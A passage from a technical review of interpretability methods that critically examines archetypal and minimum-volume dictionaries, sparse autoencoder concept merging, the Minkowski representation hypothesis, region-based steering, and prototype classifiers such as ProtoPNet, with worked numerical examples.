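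The perfect scores for minimum volume would be hard to reproduce on a neural network. Finding the smallest simplex is NP-hard in general, so practical algorithms may not find it. The method also finds no more atoms than the rank of the data, far fewer than most SAEs have. Barbarino and colleagues point out that when data are only just sufficiently scattered, even tiny noise can move the smallest simplex far from the true one. They prove that a stronger condition, with a larger ball, gives some protection against noise. But the noise their general theorem tolerates shrinks as $1/r^{9/2}$, where $r$ is the number of concepts, so going from 10 concepts to 1,000 cuts it by a factor of a billion if everything else stays the same.

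Abdolali and Gillis (2020), in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, look for the sides of the simplex directly by finding the flat surfaces that contain the most data points. Their method needs only a modest number of points on each side, which is usually a much weaker requirement than that the data be sufficiently scattered, and it copes better with noise and outliers. It suits the 10-at-a-time data because the side where a concept is absent has 99 times as many points as the opposite face, where it is present.

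De Handschutter, Gillis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Convex Archetypal Analysis*, keep atoms tied to examples by building them from a small set of $d$ data points, with weights that sum to one but may be as low as $-\varepsilon$. They prove that this is the same as moving each point away from the average of the $d$ points, by $d\varepsilon$ times its distance from that average, and then taking weighted averages with nonnegative weights. With 20 points and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each point ends up twice as far from the average as it started. The algorithm starts with a tiny $\varepsilon$ and doubles it as long as the reconstruction error keeps falling.

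They tested this on 1,000 noise-free artificial data points with 10 coordinates each, made from seven concepts. The table gives the average angle between true and recovered atoms, after subtracting from each atom the mean of its entries. The last column gives the results for a method that assumes separability.

| Largest share of any concept in an example | Near-convex | Minimum volume | Successive nonnegative projection |
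|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | under 0.01° | under 0.01° | under 0.01° |
| 90% | 0.4° | 0.7° | 5.6° |
| 80% | 0.7° | 3.1° | 13.3° |
| 70% | 2.0° | 11.0° | 27.1° |

All three methods work when pure examples exist, and selecting data points gets worse fastest as purity falls. With purity capped at 80% and the heaviest noise tested, even the near-convex atoms were off by 25° on average. A 70% share is also much higher than the 10% in the 10-at-a-time data. Signed weights can therefore recover concepts just outside the data, but these results are only weak evidence about a network that mixes many concepts in each activation.

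### What sparsity does to accompanied concepts

An SAE has neither labels nor a volume penalty, so its sparsity rule largely determines whether it separates concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that the best SAE may merge concepts that often occur together. Suppose an SAE can use only one atom per activation, and each activation contains one or both of two perpendicular concepts. An atom for a single concept removes one unit of squared error if its concept is present. A merged atom removes two units if both are present and half a unit if only one is. The merged atom therefore removes more error on average than two separate atoms when more than a third of the activations contain both concepts.

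With 10 random concepts at a time out of 1,000, that share is below 0.5% for any given pair, so merging them has little benefit. Merging is mainly a risk for concepts that always occur with the same others. In one small experiment, Mencattini and colleagues started an SAE with nearly pure atoms, and training rotated them into mixtures because that lowered the error.

A larger dictionary may help separate concepts that usually occur together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives the example of a language with so few words that it uses a single word, "sidewalktree", for a tree next to a sidewalk. This saves space as long as trees usually stand next to sidewalks. But describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which creates pressure to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". The argument only holds if some trees appear alone, or at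 least alongside different things.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, is less hopeful about larger dictionaries. With a penalty on the total of the codes and unlimited atoms, one of the best possible dictionaries has a separate atom for every data point. If atoms have length one, an activation with 10 concepts needs codes that total 10 when each concept has its own atom, but only about 3.2 when a single atom represents the whole combination. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ combinations of 10 concepts out of 1,000, so no dictionary could have an atom for each, but it could still have atoms for the most common ones.

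Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary can't have an atom that is active only when another one is, unless the two point in the same direction. A "labrador" atom alongside a "dog" atom that is active for every dog is therefore unstable. The dictionary may instead have one atom per breed, or a "dog" atom that is inactive for labradors and a "labrador" atom that includes the dog concept. A minimum-volume method also returns this last pair. The proof applies to dictionary learning with this penalty and an unrestricted encoder, so a TopK SAE may not behave in exactly the same way.

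### HiPACE and the collapse on Pythia

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask whether archetypal SAEs are especially likely to lose such concepts. They study families with a parent concept, such as fruit, and $K$ children, such as apple and pear. Each child is the parent direction plus $\alpha$ times a direction of its own. Suppose $k$ children are present and every active atom costs $\lambda$. Separate atoms for the children rebuild the activation exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single parent atom costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent atom is therefore at least as cheap once

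$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

When they trained ordinary TopK SAEs on artificial families, the switch came close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

For archetypal SAEs, they assume that an atom in the hull can't be a pure child, and that the closest available atom contains $\alpha/\sqrt{K}$ of each other child's own direction. They call this contamination. It gives the child atoms an error of $\alpha^2 k^2/K$ and lowers the threshold to

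$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k\,(1 - k/K)}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and four of the family's eight children present, the threshold falls from 1.33 to 0.67, so an archetypal SAE would lose the children at half the sparsity penalty. Zhang and colleagues present this as a heuristic, not a theorem, but report that experiments on artificial data confirm the lower threshold.

The assumption doesn't fit the data. Each child is present independently with probability 0.3, so in a family of eight, any given child occurs alone in about 2.5% of samples, or roughly 490 times in 20,000. The hull therefore contains pure child atoms. In a family of 32, a given child would probably never occur alone in 20,000 samples, so contamination should be a greater risk, but under the formula, the effect vanishes as families grow. If archetypal SAEs do switch earlier on these data, the choice of reference points or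 the training is a more likely cause than the hull itself.

Zhang and colleagues also report that archetypal SAEs "collapse" on activations from Pythia-160m. They gave the model words for one child at a time and recorded the most active atom. With the archetypal SAE, this was the family's most common top atom 100% of the time, so all the children in a family shared it. They take this as consistent with the heuristic, whose threshold falls to zero when all the children are present.

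But these inputs had one child at a time. With $k = 1$, using a child atom is no less sparse than using the parent atom and leaves less error, so the theory predicts no collapse, even with the assumed contamination. The measure is also doubtful. In a preregistered test on an ordinary SAE, its correlation with the predicted threshold was +0.41, although the theory predicted −0.6 or lower, and Zhang and colleagues traced the result mostly to family size. An atom representing an offset common to all activations could also be the most active one for every word, which would be easy to check by seeing whether unrelated families have the same top atom. The collapse is consistent with the poor reconstruction that *Ablating Archetypes* found for the same model, so archetypal SAEs probably have a problem on Pythia, but contamination is not an established cause.

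### How to tell that a concept is missing

A researcher who suspects that a dictionary lacks a concept can collect examples with and without it, matched as closely as possible in everything else. They can then compute the difference of means twice, once from the original activations and once from the dictionary's reconstructions. If the reconstructed difference is much shorter or points in a different direction, the dictionary has lost part of the concept. If the reconstructed difference is close to the original but comes from small changes in many codes, the dictionary has kept the information, but no single atom represents the concept.

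If you don't have a particular missing concept in mind, you can look for one in the reconstruction errors. A direction in which the errors vary a lot suggests a missing concept, and the examples with the largest errors along it may show what the concept is. This works best for concepts that vary independently of the ones in the dictionary. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary can leave such a concept in the errors, but not a concept that occurs only with one the dictionary already represents. For example, if "labrador" has no atom, the "dog" atom tilts towards "labrador", so small errors don't rule out a merged concept.

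Merged concepts are easier to notice in data where concepts that usually occur together appear separately. Dorrell tested pairs of atoms from an SAE for GPT-2 small and found none that broke the optimality rule on the SAE's training data or English Wikipedia, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for instance, an atom for the grammar of "as" and "like" was active only when an atom for French loanwords was. If one atom is active only when another is, the dictionary probably doesn't suit the new data and may have merged or missed concepts in it.

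Archetypal methods have their own warning signs. If the reconstruction error keeps falling as atoms move farther outside the hull, the pure concepts may lie beyond the data. In a centered archetypal SAE, a very short atom with very large codes suggests that the atom's direction barely fits inside the hull.

An example in which one atom has nearly all the code looks pure, but that atom may merge several concepts. If a dictionary had the pairs (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) as atoms, each pair would look perfectly pure because it would use only one atom, even though it contains two concepts. Interpretability scores are not a safe guide either. Mencattini and colleagues tested common metrics on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2, and none clearly behaved as a measure of merging should. Scores based on a language model's descriptions of the atoms did worse than much simpler ones.

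Editing an input is a more direct test. If an atom combines boats and water equally, removing either one from a picture of a boat on water should roughly halve the atom's code. If the atom represents only boats, removing the water should barely change its code, and removing the boat should reduce its code to zero.

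## Reading and steering with archetypes as points and regions

The atoms of an archetypal SAE come from data points, but the SAE still uses them as directions. A code can be any non-negative number, so doubling it means twice as much of the concept. Classical archetypal analysis treats an archetype as a point. Its codes sum to one, so a reconstruction can approach or reach an archetype but can't go past it.

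*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls these two views concepts as directions and concepts as points. Suppose a "rabbit" atom is at (4, 0) and an activation is at (8, 0). The atom is present at double strength if we treat it as a direction, but if we treat it as a point, the activation is 4 away from it, as far as the origin is.

### A sum of mixtures

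Landmarks have trouble with activations that contain several concepts at once, because each landmark then stands for a whole combination. Fel and colleagues proposed a way around this in October 2025, in the same work as their 32,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2. Their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis divides the archetypes into groups. Each activation uses a few groups, takes a weighted average within each one, and adds the averages:

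$$x = \sum_{g \in S}\;\sum_{j \in g} z_j a_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in g} z_j = 1 \;\text{ for each } g \in S.$$

Here $S$ is the set of active groups, $a_j$ is an archetype and $z_j$ is its weight. The name comes from the Minkowski sum of several shapes, which is the set of all points you can reach by adding one point from each shape.

Suppose one group describes animals, with archetypes for rabbit at (4, 0, 0) and fox at (0, 4, 0). Another describes depth, with archetypes for near at (0, 0, 1) and far at (0, 0, 3). An image patch that is 75% rabbit and 25% fox, halfway between near and far, has the activation

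$$(3, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (3, 1, 2).$$

All the possible activations form a rectangle whose corners are near rabbit (4, 0, 1), far rabbit (4, 0, 3), near fox (0, 4, 1) and far fox (0, 4, 3). Classical archetypal analysis would need those four corners as its archetypes, and each combines an animal with a depth. As groups are added, the corners can quickly outnumber the groups' archetypes. Ten groups of three contain 30 archetypes, but their sum can have up to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, corners.

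Bhalla and colleagues prove that if landmarks closely follow such combined data, they can't also lie close to a single concept. When two concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces, every landmark's distance from the first concept's own shape is at least the length of the second concept's shortest vector, minus the approximation error. In the example, every landmark is at least 1 away from the line between rabbit and fox. This bound depends on the origin, because subtracting the mean makes depth run from −1 to 1, and a landmark at medium depth then lies exactly on that line.

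Fel and colleagues took part of the idea from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who models concepts as convex regions in spaces with dimensions such as color or weight. If two objects belong to a concept, so does everything on the straight line between them. His theory describes how people categorize things, so it is a reason to try the hypothesis but isn't evidence about neural networks.

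### The argument from attention

The main theoretical argument is that a transformer's attention layers already compute sums of mixtures. It works in three steps:

1. An attention head gives every token (an image patch or word piece) a positive weight, and the weights sum to one. Its output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, so it lies in their convex hull.
2. The head's output goes through a matrix. This moves the corners of the hull but leaves the weights unchanged.
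3. The attention block adds up the results from all its heads, so its output lies in the Minkowski sum of their hulls.

In the example, one head could put weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the rabbit and fox vectors while another put 0.5 on each of the depth vectors. The sum of the two heads' outputs would be (3, 1, 2). If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, its output is close to a corner of its hull.

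Fel and colleagues also prove that the heads can reach every point of the Minkowski sum if each head can produce any pattern of attention scores. That condition fails in the version of DINOv2 they studied. An image has 261 tokens, but each head computes its scores from a query of 64 numbers, so it can't set all the scores independently. The outputs still lie inside the sum but may not fill it.

A more serious gap is that the value vectors come from the image itself, so each image has its own landmarks, while the hypothesis requires one set of archetypes shared by all images. The proof also covers only the output of the attention block. The network adds this output to the block's input and passes the result through a feed-forward block, whose non-linear functions generally don't preserve weighted averages.

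DINOv2's training is another reason to expect landmarks. One part of the objective compares whole images with 128,000 learned prototypes, and another compares hidden patches with a separate set of the same size. Fel and colleagues suggest that this favors activations that mix landmarks from several sets. But an additional small network transforms the activations before the comparison, so the activations themselves may not contain these mixtures.

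### What the DINOv2 measurements show

Classical archetypal analysis reconstructed the tokens of individual images more accurately than the SAE did, even though it constrains both atoms and codes. It used a separate fit for each image, with about 10 archetypes per fit.

The comparison favors archetypal analysis because it fits new archetypes for each image, using the same 261 tokens it then reconstructs. Ten archetypes with 768 coordinates each amount to 7,680 numbers chosen for a single image. The SAE uses one dictionary for all of ImageNet and can adapt to an image only through its codes, with only a few active per token.

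The result also doesn't require convex mixtures. Ten archetypes span a flat surface of at most nine dimensions, and PCA finds the best-fitting surface of that kind, so nine PCA components fitted to the same image would reconstruct the tokens at least as well. The experiment therefore shows that the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions, which Fel and colleagues had already found using PCA. A better test would measure how much accuracy archetypal analysis loses compared with PCA, and whether archetypes from one image can reconstruct another. It would also need more than one group, since classical archetypal analysis never adds mixtures together.

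A second experiment compared two kinds of paths between tokens. Straight lines quickly moved away from the real tokens. Paths through a graph that connects each token to its nearest neighbors stayed close to them, but this is almost guaranteed because these paths consist of short steps between real tokens.

Fel and colleagues count this in favor of the hypothesis, but a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex. If two tokens use the same groups, the hypothesis implies that the line between them stays in the allowed region. For example, the midpoint between near rabbit and far fox is (2, 2, 2), which is inside the rectangle. The lines could still leave the data if the tokens use different groups, or if real tokens fill only part of the region. They could also leave the data without any such structure, since the midpoint of two activations need not resemble either one.

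The third piece of evidence is that archetypes fell into blocks that tend to be active together, as expected if they form groups. But these blocks appeared after clustering, which places similar archetypes next to each other and can make weak patterns look like blocks. Fel and colleagues did compare the codes of their 32,000-atom SAE with random and shuffled versions, and they found no clear blocks among those codes.

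The team describes all of this evidence as preliminary and says other geometries could also produce it. The measurements are observational and come from one model, and the team doesn't claim to have identified the groups or refuted the view that concepts are directions.

### One shape, two sets of groups

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be impossible to identify the groups from the activations of one layer. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with a rectangle, which is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment. The horizontal segment is also the sum of two shorter ones, and there are infinitely many ways to choose their lengths.

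Those alternatives at least agree on the directions involved. A hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1) allows two quite different readings:

| Reading | Groups of archetypes | How it produces the corner (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | (1, 0) + (0, 0) |
| Three segments | (−½, 0), (½, 0) and (0, −½), (0, ½) and (−½, ½), (½, −½) | (½, 0) + (0, ½) + (½, −½) |

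One researcher could report two concepts with three extremes each, and another could report three concepts with two opposite extremes each. Both readings use six archetypes and give the same hexagon, so its outline can't favor either one, although the spread of the data inside it might.

The amount of ambiguity depends on the shape. The general proof by Fel and colleagues represents a shape as a function that gives how far it extends in each direction, then splits that function into a smaller one and a remainder. But the remainder doesn't always describe a convex shape. A triangle, for example, can only be split into smaller copies of itself, possibly shifted.

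Whatever shape the regions have, if two groups are always active together, adding a vector to every archetype in one group and subtracting it from every archetype in the other does not change the data. The locations of the archetypes are therefore partly arbitrary. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and activations from earlier layers, which contain some information about how the network combined the two groups.

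### Other models with convex codes or regions

SpaDE, from *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), reverses the constraints of an archetypal SAE. Its atoms can lie anywhere, but its codes are non-negative and sum to one. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) gives its encoder as

$$f = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d(x, W)),$$

where $d(x, W)$ contains the squared distances from activation $x$ to a set of learned prototypes and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the codes fall with distance. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the rest sum to one. With squared distances of 1, 2 and 5 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are −0.5, −1 and −2.5. Subtracting −1.25 from each gives codes of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

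*Projecting Assumptions* relates SpaDE to an earlier method, k-Deep Simplex, whose codes also sum to one. Penalizing that sum would have no effect because it never changes, so k-Deep Simplex penalizes codes more for distant atoms, which makes each data point use atoms near it. *Projecting Assumptions* also proves that every standard sparse coding problem has an equivalent k-Deep Simplex problem, so a good fit with convex codes is not enough to show that the concepts are regions.

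Mixtures of factor analyzers (MFA) describe regions more directly. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained them on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000 to 32,000 regions per model layer. In region $k$, an activation is

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centroid and the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions in which activations vary around it. The weights that assign an activation to regions sum to one, but the local coordinates $z_k$ can be negative. In one Llama region, moving towards the centroid made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. The local directions separated fantasy, television and spy stories.

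Some information seems to depend on the region and some on the position inside it. In Gemma, centroids alone matched the full model's accuracy of about 86% on a test of finding and changing facts, such as which continent something belongs to. On multiple-choice questions, where the method had to change which position the model's answer pointed to, using only centroids cut accuracy from 80% to 39%.

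Reconstruction results for MFA are mixed. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs always had lower error, but their figures show the largest MFA with lower error in two of the four layers tested. In a different layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that MFA explained about 55% of the variance and SpaDE about 62%, compared with at least 84% for direction-based SAEs. Both MFA and SpaDE describe an activation with a single set of weights that sum to one, so neither can add together separate groups.

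*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) kept the groups but dropped the convex weights. Its block-sparse featurizers activate a few blocks of directions at a time and allow positive and negative codes within each block. On artificial sums of known curved shapes, three versions of the featurizer recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The published form of MFA also failed to recover the shapes. The artificial data followed the assumptions behind block sparsity, so this test can't show that real networks follow them too, but it does suggest that groups can be useful without landmarks. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, most blocks needed only two to four dimensions.

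Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that categories in language models correspond to polytopes (shapes with flat sides and corners) whose geometry reflects relations of meaning. The convex hull of any finite set of vectors is a polytope, so the interesting questions are whether the relations hold and whether points between the corners behave like mixtures of them.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for polytopes inside groups of SAE atoms, which is close to what the Minkowski hypothesis calls for. It clusters the atoms, then, for each cluster, reconstructs the cluster's contribution to each activation and fits archetypes to it. A cluster is a candidate if the error stops falling sharply at three or more archetypes, since two would only describe a line segment. The archetypes come from a deep version of archetypal analysis, so they may partly reflect that method's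 transformation of the data.

### Moving towards a landmark

The usual way to steer a model is to add a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation. With a landmark $\mu$, one can instead move part of the way towards it:

$$x' = x + \alpha v \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu.$$

The second formula equals $x + \alpha(\mu - x)$, so it also adds a vector, but that vector depends on the starting point $x$. It reaches the landmark at $\alpha = 1$, which gives steering a natural stopping point. Fel and colleagues expect that adding more of a direction will first move an activation toward the landmark and then past it. This might explain why stronger steering often stops helping, but they only illustrate it with a diagram and don't test it.

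Moving towards a landmark also erases part of the original activation. If the patch at (3, 1, 2) moves halfway to the "near rabbit" landmark at (4, 0, 1), it ends up at (3.5, 0.5, 1.5), which is more like a rabbit but also nearer. Changing only the animal requires moving towards (4, 0, 2) instead, and so knowing which part of the activation belongs to the animal group.

Shafran and colleagues compared the two formulas in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They steered with 100 MFA centroids and 100 SAE atoms, and scored concept expression and fluency much as in the earlier semi-NMF tests. The table shows the average combined score on a scale from 0 to 2.

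| Steering vector | Adding it | Moving towards it |
|---|---|---|
| MFA centroid | 0.124 | 0.240 |
| SAE atom | 0.195 | 0.177 |

Scores varied by about 0.2 from one atom to another, so the averages have a standard error of roughly 0.02. Centroids clearly worked better as landmarks. The drop in SAE performance when Shafran and colleagues moved towards the atom is within the noise, although they say performance "degraded sharply".

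The centroid result could be explained more simply by the offset that all activations share. Adding a raw centroid adds a second copy of this offset, while moving towards the centroid doesn't. Adding the centroid minus the overall mean would be a fairer comparison, and would show whether the location itself matters.

In the main experiment, which used 250 centroids or atoms per layer, the median score for steering towards centroids was about twice that of SAE steering in Gemma. In Llama it was about a third higher overall, though one of the two layers lowered this average. Scores rose because the text expressed the concept more strongly, but it was slightly less fluent on average. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than steering towards centroids, as did ReFT-r1, a method that learns directions from labelled examples.

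Steering towards the average of real activations can produce abnormal predictions along the way. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies a language model that predicts numbers from a bell curve, and tries to move the curve's mean from 300 to 500 by adding a multiple of the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. When the mean reached 500, the predicted numbers were much too spread out. For an activation that starts at the average for 300, adding this difference is the same as moving towards the average for 700. The halfway point is a weighted average of real activations, but it doesn't produce the predictions the model normally makes for a mean of 500.

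Using several landmarks can help follow a curve. Bhalla and colleagues divided concepts such as temperature and color into 5 to 10 ranges, computed the centroid of each range, and moved from one centroid to the next in small steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly along the path. The method needs examples with known values of the concept. The prompts were also nearly identical except for that value, so the experiment doesn't show how to find such a path in ordinary text.

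## Building prototypes into a classifier and checking what they show

The methods described so far look for concepts in a trained network, whereas prototype networks use examples from the start. They compare patches of an image with patches from their training images, and only the results of these comparisons reach the final layer. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species.

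### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, called the backbone, without its classification layer. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the backbone and two small added layers produce a 7 × 7 grid of activations, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is a learned vector of the same length. Each class has ten of its own, so the bird model has 2,000. Classification takes four steps:

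1. Measure the squared distance $d^2$ between each prototype and each of the 49 activations.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the score finite. The score rises as the distance shrinks.
3. Keep only the highest score for each prototype, which comes from the patch closest to it.
4. For each class, multiply the scores by that class's weights and add them up. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

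Here is a small example with two classes, two prototypes per class, and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The image has a head patch at (0.9, 0.2), a wing patch at (0.3, 0.8) and a background patch at (0.1, 0.1).

| Prototype | Location | Closest patch | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | (0.9, 0.3) | head | 0.01 | 3.92 |
| Woodpecker wing | (0.4, 0.6) | wing | 0.05 | 2.86 |
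| Sparrow head | (0.6, 0.2) | head | 0.09 | 2.39 |
| Sparrow wing | (0.7, 0.8) | wing | 0.16 | 1.92 |

If each class gives its own prototypes a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, "woodpecker" scores 6.78 and "sparrow" scores 4.31. The softmax gives "woodpecker" a probability of 92%. In a real case, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for one of its species' head prototypes and 4.4 for a wing prototype.

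### Training and projection

Training has three stages, which can repeat. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes while the class weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. It minimizes the usual classification loss plus $\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}$, where

$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p \in P_{y_i}}\, \min_{z \in x_i} \|z - p\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}}\, \min_{z \in x_i} \|z - p\|^2.$$

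Here $z$ ranges over the activations of image $x_i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for its class. The cluster loss, Clst, is low when every image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss, Sep, is low when every image has all its patches far from the prototypes of other classes. If the image in the example is a woodpecker, it contributes 0.01 to the cluster loss and −0.09 to the separation loss.

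The cluster loss depends only on the closest pair of patch and prototype in each image, so nine of a class's ten prototypes could lie on background without raising the loss. Chen and colleagues found such background prototypes, which they identified by checking whether a prototype's nearest training patches came from several classes, and removed them.

The second stage, projection, ties the prototypes to real examples. It replaces each prototype with the closest activation from any training image of the same class:

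$$p \leftarrow \arg\min_{z}\, \|z - p\|.$$

After this step, each prototype is an exemplar, like the atoms chosen without a classifier in earlier sections. Unlike those atoms, the prototypes don't have to reconstruct anything, so they can leave out whatever doesn't help tell the classes apart.

The third stage adjusts only the class weights, with a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards zero. This reduces reasoning of the form "it's a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

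Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the prediction was confident enough. Their theorem requires the following, for some number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

- Each prototype's closest patch in the image stays the same.
- Each prototype of the correct class lies at most $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ from that patch, and moves by at most $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ times this distance.
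- Each prototype of another class moves by at most $\theta$ times its distance from its closest patch, minus $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1-1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$.
- Every class has $m$ prototypes, with a weight of 1 for its own and 0 for the rest.

Projection can then lower the correct class's score, or raise another class's score, by at most

$$\Delta = m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big).$$

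The prediction stays the same if the correct class led by at least $2\Delta$. With ten prototypes per class and $\delta = 0.5$, prototypes of the correct class may move by up to 22% of their distance from the image's patch, and the lead must be at least 16.2.

This guarantee is conservative. With ten prototypes, it requires a lead of at least 13.9, even if they move so little that the scores hardly change. In the example, suppose projection moves the woodpecker-head prototype from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.3). It has moved as far as its original distance from the head patch, while the theorem covers moves of at most 41% of that distance. Yet the woodpecker score falls only from 6.78 to 6.39, and the prediction doesn't change.

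Even in 2018, building in prototypes reduced accuracy only modestly. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary classifier with four of six backbones, and 1.5 and 2.9 points more accurate with the two VGG backbones. The absolute figures, between 76% and 80%, are probably a little too high. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, found that the original code used accuracy on the test images to guide training, and that none of the successors' published code they examined had a separate validation set.

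### What it means to build the examples in

In ProtoPNet, a prototype contributes exactly its similarity times its weight, so deleting the woodpecker-head prototype in the example lowers the woodpecker score by 3.92. The design therefore shows whether the model uses a prototype, whereas checking whether a model uses a sparse autoencoder's atom takes an experiment, such as ablation. Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet's approach with collecting the images that most activate a unit of an already trained network. Those images may look like prototypes, but the network never compares anything with them.

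However, the guarantee covers only the last step. The backbone still turns pixels into activations in ways that nobody has explained, and a high similarity score means only that two activations are close. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, makes the related point that a model can use prototypes directly in its predictions without making their meaning explicit.

ProtoPNet also doesn't explain an existing network, because training changes the backbone and the prototypes describe the resulting model. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) points out that training the backbone and prototypes together also makes it impossible to separate the quality of the prototypes from the effect of retraining. The paper therefore compares its own method only with classifiers that use the same frozen features.

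### Shared prototypes, trees and sparse scoring

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on part-prototype models, which grew out of ProtoPNet. Much of this work is on reducing the number of prototypes. Many birds have similar wings, so giving each species its own ten prototypes produces many near-copies. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes from different classes after training. ProtoPool learns which prototypes from a common pool each class should use, and needs only 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species. Its training also rewards prototypes that score much higher on their best patch than on the average patch, which discourages prototypes that represent background.

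A classifier with fewer prototypes doesn't always give shorter explanations. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, checked how often a model reaches the same decision using only the ten prototypes that respond most strongly to an image. ProtoPool did so for only 12% of images, and for 39% with 100 prototypes. ProtoPNet usually needed far fewer to reach the same decision, although it has ten times as many prototypes in total as ProtoPool.

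ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each node checks whether one prototype is present in the image, and the results determine the class. During training, an image goes down both branches of each node with different weights, but the finished tree can follow a single path. The bird model makes each decision in at most ten steps. A tree can use the absence of a part as evidence, which ProtoPNet's last training stage discourages.

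PIP-Net shares prototypes between classes and allows only non-negative class weights, most of them zero. If it finds no confident match, it can decline to choose a class. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, use a similar scoring layer. For an activation $z$ and prototypes $c_1, \dots, c_M$, the score for prototype $m$ is

$$p_m(z) = \frac{e^{\alpha\cos(z,\,c_m)}}{\sum_{j=1}^M e^{\alpha\cos(z,\,c_j)}}.$$

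Each patch's score is divided among the prototypes, and a larger $\alpha$ gives the closest prototype a larger share. If a patch has cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 with three prototypes and $\alpha = 10$, the scores are 0.88, 0.12 and less than 0.01. The model keeps each prototype's highest score across all patches, then adds these up with non-negative weights. Because it keeps only the highest score, the model can't count repeated features, so two wing bars score no more than one.

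PIP-Net has no projection step, and Janusz and colleagues note that its prototypes may not match any training patch. A reader has to interpret the prototypes from their top-activating examples, which still don't constrain what a direction means.

### Several patches per prototype, and keeping prototypes apart

A single patch can be hard to interpret. A picture of a white pelican's head could stand for the white neck, the orange beak or the shape of the beak. ProtoConcepts therefore represents each prototype by several patches, so readers can look for what they share. Elhadri and colleagues point out that readers still have to name the shared feature themselves. Deformable ProtoPNet instead splits a prototype into smaller parts that can shift relative to one another as the bird changes pose.

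Prototypes of the same class can also end up representing the same thing. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that this is inevitable without a hard constraint. They attribute it to neural collapse, the tendency of long training to compress all the activations of a class towards their average. If every patch of a woodpecker has the same activation, all ten woodpecker prototypes will move to that point. Their method, AMP, requires the prototypes of a class to have length one and be at right angles to one another. If $U$ is the matrix with these prototypes as columns and $f$ is a patch's activation, the basic class score is $\|U^\top f\|^2$.

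The argument seems too strong. It requires beak patches and background patches to become identical, which doesn't happen in a trained ProtoPNet. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) compared all 9,000 pairs of same-class prototypes in one such network and found 63 identical pairs and another 93 very close ones, less than 2% in total. If the patches did become identical, the remedy would fail too, because forcing vectors apart can't restore differences that the activations no longer contain.

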